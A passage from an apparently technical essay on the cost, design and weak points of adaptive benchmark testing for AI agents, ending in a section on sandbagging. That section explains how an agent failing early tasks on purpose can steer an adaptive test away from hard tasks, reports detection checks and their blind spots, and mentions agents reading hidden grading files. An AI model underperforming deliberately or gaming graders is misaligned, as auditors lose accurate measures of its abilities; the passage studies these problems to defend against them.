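With ten runs and a 62% saving, the break-even point is 16.2 agents, so the short test starts to save money overall with the 17th agent. Making the test adaptive changes this only slightly. In She and Lin's study, the best adaptive test needed a quarter fewer questions than a fixed subset of similar accuracy. Cutting the short test's $276 cost by a quarter would save another $69 per agent and lower the break-even point from 17 agents to 15. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled labor, $69 pays for less than half an hour of work.

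The break-even point is often lower than 17 agents. An auditor who has already evaluated ten agents in full for other reasons gets the response matrix at no extra cost and saves money from the first short test. Public results can also lower the break-even point. If six of the ten full runs are available online, the auditor pays for only four and breaks even after giving the short test to seven agents.

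Other costs raise the break-even point. *Are We Testing Too Much?* includes the cost of building the short test, every later update, and every run, including full runs needed when the short test gives an unclear answer. If an engineer spends 40 hours setting up the test, the labor adds $6,000 and the break-even point rises from 17 agents to 30. Ndzomga also recommends occasional full runs to check that the short test still ranks agents correctly, and a new selection if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. If every fifth agent takes the full benchmark, it takes 21 agents to recover the cost of ten calibration runs.

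The team at Meta that She and Lin studied tested its agent about 11 times a day, so it would reach 17 runs within two days. An auditor who sees a dozen finished models a year would need almost a year and a half to get there. By then the selection would probably be out of date, since Ndzomga saw its quality decline within three and a half months. An auditor who follows one model through training is much closer to Meta's situation.

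### The same sum with newer prices

Full runs now cost much more than Ndzomga's medians. *EarlyEval* lists prices from June 2026 for five software and research benchmarks, all run with the OpenHands scaffold. One pass over all five cost $5,699 with Claude 5, $3,095 with GPT-5.5 and $2,747 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*EarthVerse* (2026), which tests scientific agents on Earth systems and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $43 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The ten models with listed prices cost $13,575 in total.

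The table assumes ten calibration runs and a 62% saving in every case. Nobody has measured the saving on most of the newer benchmarks.

| Calibration runs | Later agents | Cost of calibration | Saved per later agent | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ndzomga's medians | Ndzomga's medians | $7,230 | $447 | 17 |
| Average of the three June 2026 models | The same average | $38,470 | $2,377 | 17 |
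| Average of the three June 2026 models | Priced like Claude 5 | $38,470 | $3,521 | 11 |
| Average of the three June 2026 models | Priced like Gemini 3.1 Pro | $38,470 | $1,697 | 23 |
| The ten *EarthVerse* models | Priced like Claude Fable 5 | $13,575 | $2,021 | 7 |

Calibration therefore pays off fastest when the calibration agents are cheap and the audited agents are expensive. The savings from auditing one agent as expensive as Claude Fable 5 would cover ten calibration runs at DeepSeek V4 Flash's price of $44. But cheap models are usually weaker, and difficulty estimates from weak models are least reliable for the strong models that auditors care about most. Calibrating on a mix of models that includes the audited model's predecessor is safer but costs more.

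The saving also depends on which tasks the short test drops. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents formalize advanced mathematics for the proof checker Lean. Its 3,069 runs by nine models cost $125,606, and unsuccessful runs accounted for 62% of that. The 125 tasks that at most one model solved made up 37% of the benchmark but 52% of the spending, so a run on one of them cost, on average, nearly twice as much as a run on any other task.

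An auditor who keeps the hardest tasks in the test to look for dangerous abilities therefore loses much of the saving. On *AutoformBench*, running only those 125 tasks would still cost more than half as much as running the whole benchmark.

Adaptive testing can hardly shorten some of the most expensive benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. PaperBench has only 20 papers, so an adaptive test has few to choose from. The article finds no general method for shortening benchmarks in which the agent has to train models.

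### Published results and comparable scaffolds

Public results reduce the cost of calibration only if they show which agent passed which task. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one plain file with a row for each agent's attempt at each task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Operators already have this data, but those who release it often scatter it across log files that take considerable work to combine.

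Two projects are building shared collections of model responses. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents one of them, OpenEval, which contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Its format has fields for an agent's tools, but the collection draws on question-benchmark repositories such as HELM. Each dataset has responses from between 11 and 252 models. Under the Rasch model, the estimate of each item's difficulty has an error of at least 0.60 logits with 11 models and at least 0.13 logits with 252.

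*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other project, a common format and repository for evaluation results. By May 2026 the repository held over 200,000 aggregate results for 2,273 benchmarks, including agent results from SWE-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reproducing the collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, by a conservative estimate that leaves out the agent runs. However, only the results for individual tasks matter for calibration, and contributors may leave those out.

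Auditors also need to know how each result was produced. In the repository, 98% of rows don't identify the service that ran the model. Such details can change scores considerably. One 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Batzner and colleagues repeated some published evaluations and found that the official records for one model family contained empty answers scored as zero. An evaluator who calibrated on those records would mistake a technical fault for difficult questions.

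For agents, the scaffold matters most. On CoreBench Hard, replacing the benchmark's own scaffold with Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Ge and colleagues add a fixed scaffold contribution to each model's ability, so their method can't represent a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another. An auditor with an unusual scaffold should therefore expect to pay for at least a few calibration runs in it, even if public data cover the benchmark well.

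*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that sharing results would save more than all compression techniques combined, even if each expensive evaluation were reused only once. The companies, academics, auditors and journalists who pay for overlapping runs would gain. But an auditor of an unreleased model has no earlier results for that model to reuse, and accepting the developer's own results would defeat much of the purpose of an outside audit. For auditors, shared data mainly make calibration cheaper.

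### Work that a shorter test leaves in place

Adaptive testing still requires people to build the tasks, and it even increases the demand for them because it needs a large pool. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that one long task requires a plausible project, a reproducible solution, hidden tests that are hard to fool, and a grader that gives partial credit. They partly automated the work by starting from existing scientific and engineering programs and asking agents to reproduce the programs' behavior, but they still had to check that every reference solution earned full marks and that the instructions contained enough information to satisfy the grader.

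Adaptive testing also doesn't reduce the cost of elicitation, which means drawing out an agent's best performance. The auditor still has to find a suitable scaffold and give the agent enough time. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents had three hours per task, and 42% of the successes came after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth among the 15 models instead of fourth. An adaptive test can't detect that an agent had too little time, so it will give a lower ability estimate. The auditor may do better to spend the savings on longer runs.

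A shorter test produces fewer transcripts, but reading each one takes as long as before. Li and colleagues checked successful runs for access to hidden grading files and replaced the affected results with clean ones. In an adaptive test, one false pass also changes which tasks come next, so reviewers would ideally check each result before the test continues. The $447 saved per agent in Ndzomga's data would pay for about three hours of reading at $150 an hour.

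### Running tasks in batches

An adaptive test that runs one task at a time can take longer than the full benchmark, because an evaluator with enough machines can run all of the benchmark's tasks at once. With a three-hour limit per task, 30 tasks in sequence could take up to 90 hours. METR had ten business days for its entire evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

Choosing several tasks at a time removes most of the delay. The table shows the longest possible running time for 30 tasks, assuming enough machines and no time between rounds.

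| Plan | Rounds | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 30 | 90 hours |
| Batches of six | 5 | 15 hours |
| Ten pilot tasks, then 20 chosen tasks | 2 | 6 hours |
| Fixed subset | 1 | 3 hours |

The two-round plan loses little precision. Suppose the ten pilot tasks fit the Rasch model and their difficulties are spread evenly from −2 to 2. For an agent of average ability, they provide 1.8 units of information. Combined with a prior with a standard deviation of 1, this leaves an error of about 0.6 logits. The auditor then picks 20 tasks whose difficulty equals the estimated ability. If the estimate is off by 0.6, each of these tasks provides 0.23 units of information instead of the maximum 0.25.

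All 30 tasks together provide about 6.4 units of Fisher information, which gives a standard error of 0.40 logits. Choosing every task perfectly would reduce the error to 0.37. But the auditor needs a pool with 20 tasks of about the right difficulty, and many agent benchmarks are too small to supply them.

A batch also needs quotas for repositories or types of task, because the 20 most informative tasks may otherwise be so closely related that the agent fails them together. If the test measures several abilities, the computer can choose the tasks in a batch one at a time, updating the information matrix after each choice as though that task had already run. This works because the information from a planned task depends on the current ability estimate, not on the task's result.

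An auditor could instead start a new task whenever a machine becomes free. This keeps the machines busy but can bias the choice of tasks. In Li and colleagues' setup, a run continues if the agent wrongly claims to have finished, so failed runs tend to last until the time limit. GPT-6 Astra's median time for a solved task was only 24 minutes. The first results would be mostly passes, so the next tasks chosen would be too hard until the failures came in. Waiting for the whole batch to finish avoids this bias.

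### Different tasks, comparisons and appeals

With a fixed list of tasks, a developer who disputes a result can run the same tasks and compare. After an adaptive test, the developer may object that its agent got harder tasks than a competitor's, and the auditor can answer only by defending the difficulty estimates and the statistical model. If an agent is close to a threshold, a shift of a few tenths of a logit in those estimates could change the result.

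Repeating the test may not settle the dispute, because agents are inconsistent. If the agent passes an early task that it failed the first time, the second test takes a different path. *Are We Testing Too Much?* therefore recommends keeping a complete log of each test path. Somebody else could recalculate the estimate only if the log included the starting ability, the prior, the task parameters, the order of the tasks, any random choices and every result.

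Auditors can also give all agents a common set of tasks and choose only the rest adaptively. The common set allows direct comparisons, which is partly why She and Lin's team chose fixed subsets. In a serious dispute, the auditor can run the remaining tasks in the benchmark. At Ndzomga's prices this costs about $447, the amount the short test saved, so doing it for one agent in ten gives up a tenth of the total savings.

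### Tasks that leak

Each run of a task may expose its contents to a developer, because prompts often pass through the developer's servers and people publish transcripts. An adaptive test uses its tasks unevenly. If 50 agents each take 30 tasks from a pool of 300, a task runs five times on average. But agents of similar ability get similar tasks, so the most discriminating tasks near the frontier might run in almost every test.

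Leaked tasks bias the estimate upward. Suppose an agent takes 30 tasks that match its ability, and six of them were in its training data. It passes those six and half of the others, for 18 passes and 12 failures. By Wright's approximation, its estimated ability is too high by ln(18/12), or 0.41 logits. That is more than the standard error of 0.37 for 30 well-matched tasks, and the reported standard error does not reflect this bias.

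An auditor can spread use more evenly across tasks by having the test pick at random among several informative ones, as ATLAS does, or by retiring a task after a set number of runs. Both measures make the test slightly less efficient and require a larger pool of tasks. Auditors should also recalibrate tasks regularly, because a leaked task becomes easier for new agents than its old difficulty estimate suggests.

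An auditor can publish results for individual tasks without leaking their contents by releasing only each task's number and outcomes. Ndzomga's proposed file needs only this information. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for publishing the contents as well, so that others can check whether a task measures what it is supposed to, and for shared records of how often tasks have been used and whether they have leaked. For dangerous or private tasks, publishing only the outcomes is the more sensible compromise.

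### Agents that fail on purpose

Some agents may recognize a test and deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Any test is vulnerable to this, but if an agent fails its first tasks on purpose in an adaptive test, the test moves to easier ones and may end before reaching those the agent wanted to avoid. On a full benchmark, the agent would have to fail all of those tasks, and each attempt would leave a transcript.

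Suppose an agent with an ability of 2 deliberately fails three Rasch tasks with difficulties of 0, −0.40 and −0.74. With the same prior as above, its estimated ability drops to −1.04. A task of difficulty 2 now appears to provide only 0.04 units of information, so the test does not select it.

If the agent then behaves honestly, its estimate recovers slowly. In a simplified case, the auditor gives it ten tasks of difficulty 2 regardless of its earlier results, and it passes half. Its estimate is then 0.68, compared with 1.54 if it had passed the first three tasks. After 30 such tasks, the estimates are 1.45 and 1.80. Very short tests are therefore the most vulnerable, as are tests that stop once an agent appears clearly below a threshold. A minimum length and a compulsory set of high-stakes tasks limit the effect of early failures.

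Person-fit statistics can reveal some deliberate failures. They measure how surprising an agent's pattern of results is for its estimated ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a statistic called l_z, which compares ℓ, the log-likelihood of all the results, with its expected value:

l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ

Failing a task the agent has a 95% chance of passing adds −3.0 to ℓ, while passing it adds −0.05. An agent that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones therefore gets a strongly negative l_z, even if its total score is ordinary.

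Person-fit statistics work poorly on the tasks that an adaptive test tends to select. If every task has a 50% chance of a pass, each result adds −0.69 to ℓ whether the agent passes or fails, so no pattern of results is more surprising than another. To use these statistics, an auditor has to include tasks that are easy for the agent. With ten tasks that each have a 95% chance of a pass, an honest agent would fail three or more only about 1% of the time.

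The study tested l_z on 196 questions from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the models appeared safer than they normally were. Some models received this instruction for every question, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold for suspicion to flag 10% of ordinary models.

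The statistic flagged 90% of the runs that changed one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of the runs where the change affected every question, because a model changed in this way looks like an ordinary model with a different ability level.

A second check catches most of these cases by comparing a new ability estimate from 40 questions with an older estimate for the same model. It flagged 84% of the runs in which the model had changed its behavior throughout. Together, the two checks found 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging.

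A third check compares an online service's individual answers with its earlier ones to find out whether the company has replaced the model. Using 500 answers from each of 16 services, the check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An auditor could use it to check that the model on sale still behaves like the audited one, although similar answers don't prove that the weights are the same.

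All these results come from single answers by models instructed to behave differently. The researchers caution that models trained to evade detection would probably be harder to catch, and that new settings and future models need their own calibration. Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks than the hundreds of questions used here.

False alarms are another problem. If one in a hundred models sandbags selectively, a threshold that flags 10% of honest models produces about ten false alarms for each true one. An unusual pattern can also come from a broken tool, leaked tasks or a narrow strength, such as Claude Opus 4.6's at optimization. A flag therefore justifies reading the transcripts and repeating some tasks, but is not evidence of deception on its own.

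The check against an older estimate requires a record of the model's honest performance, which an auditor of a new model doesn't have. The auditor can use the predecessor's ability as a rough guide to what to expect, but a new model that deliberately performs at its predecessor's level on every task would pass both checks.
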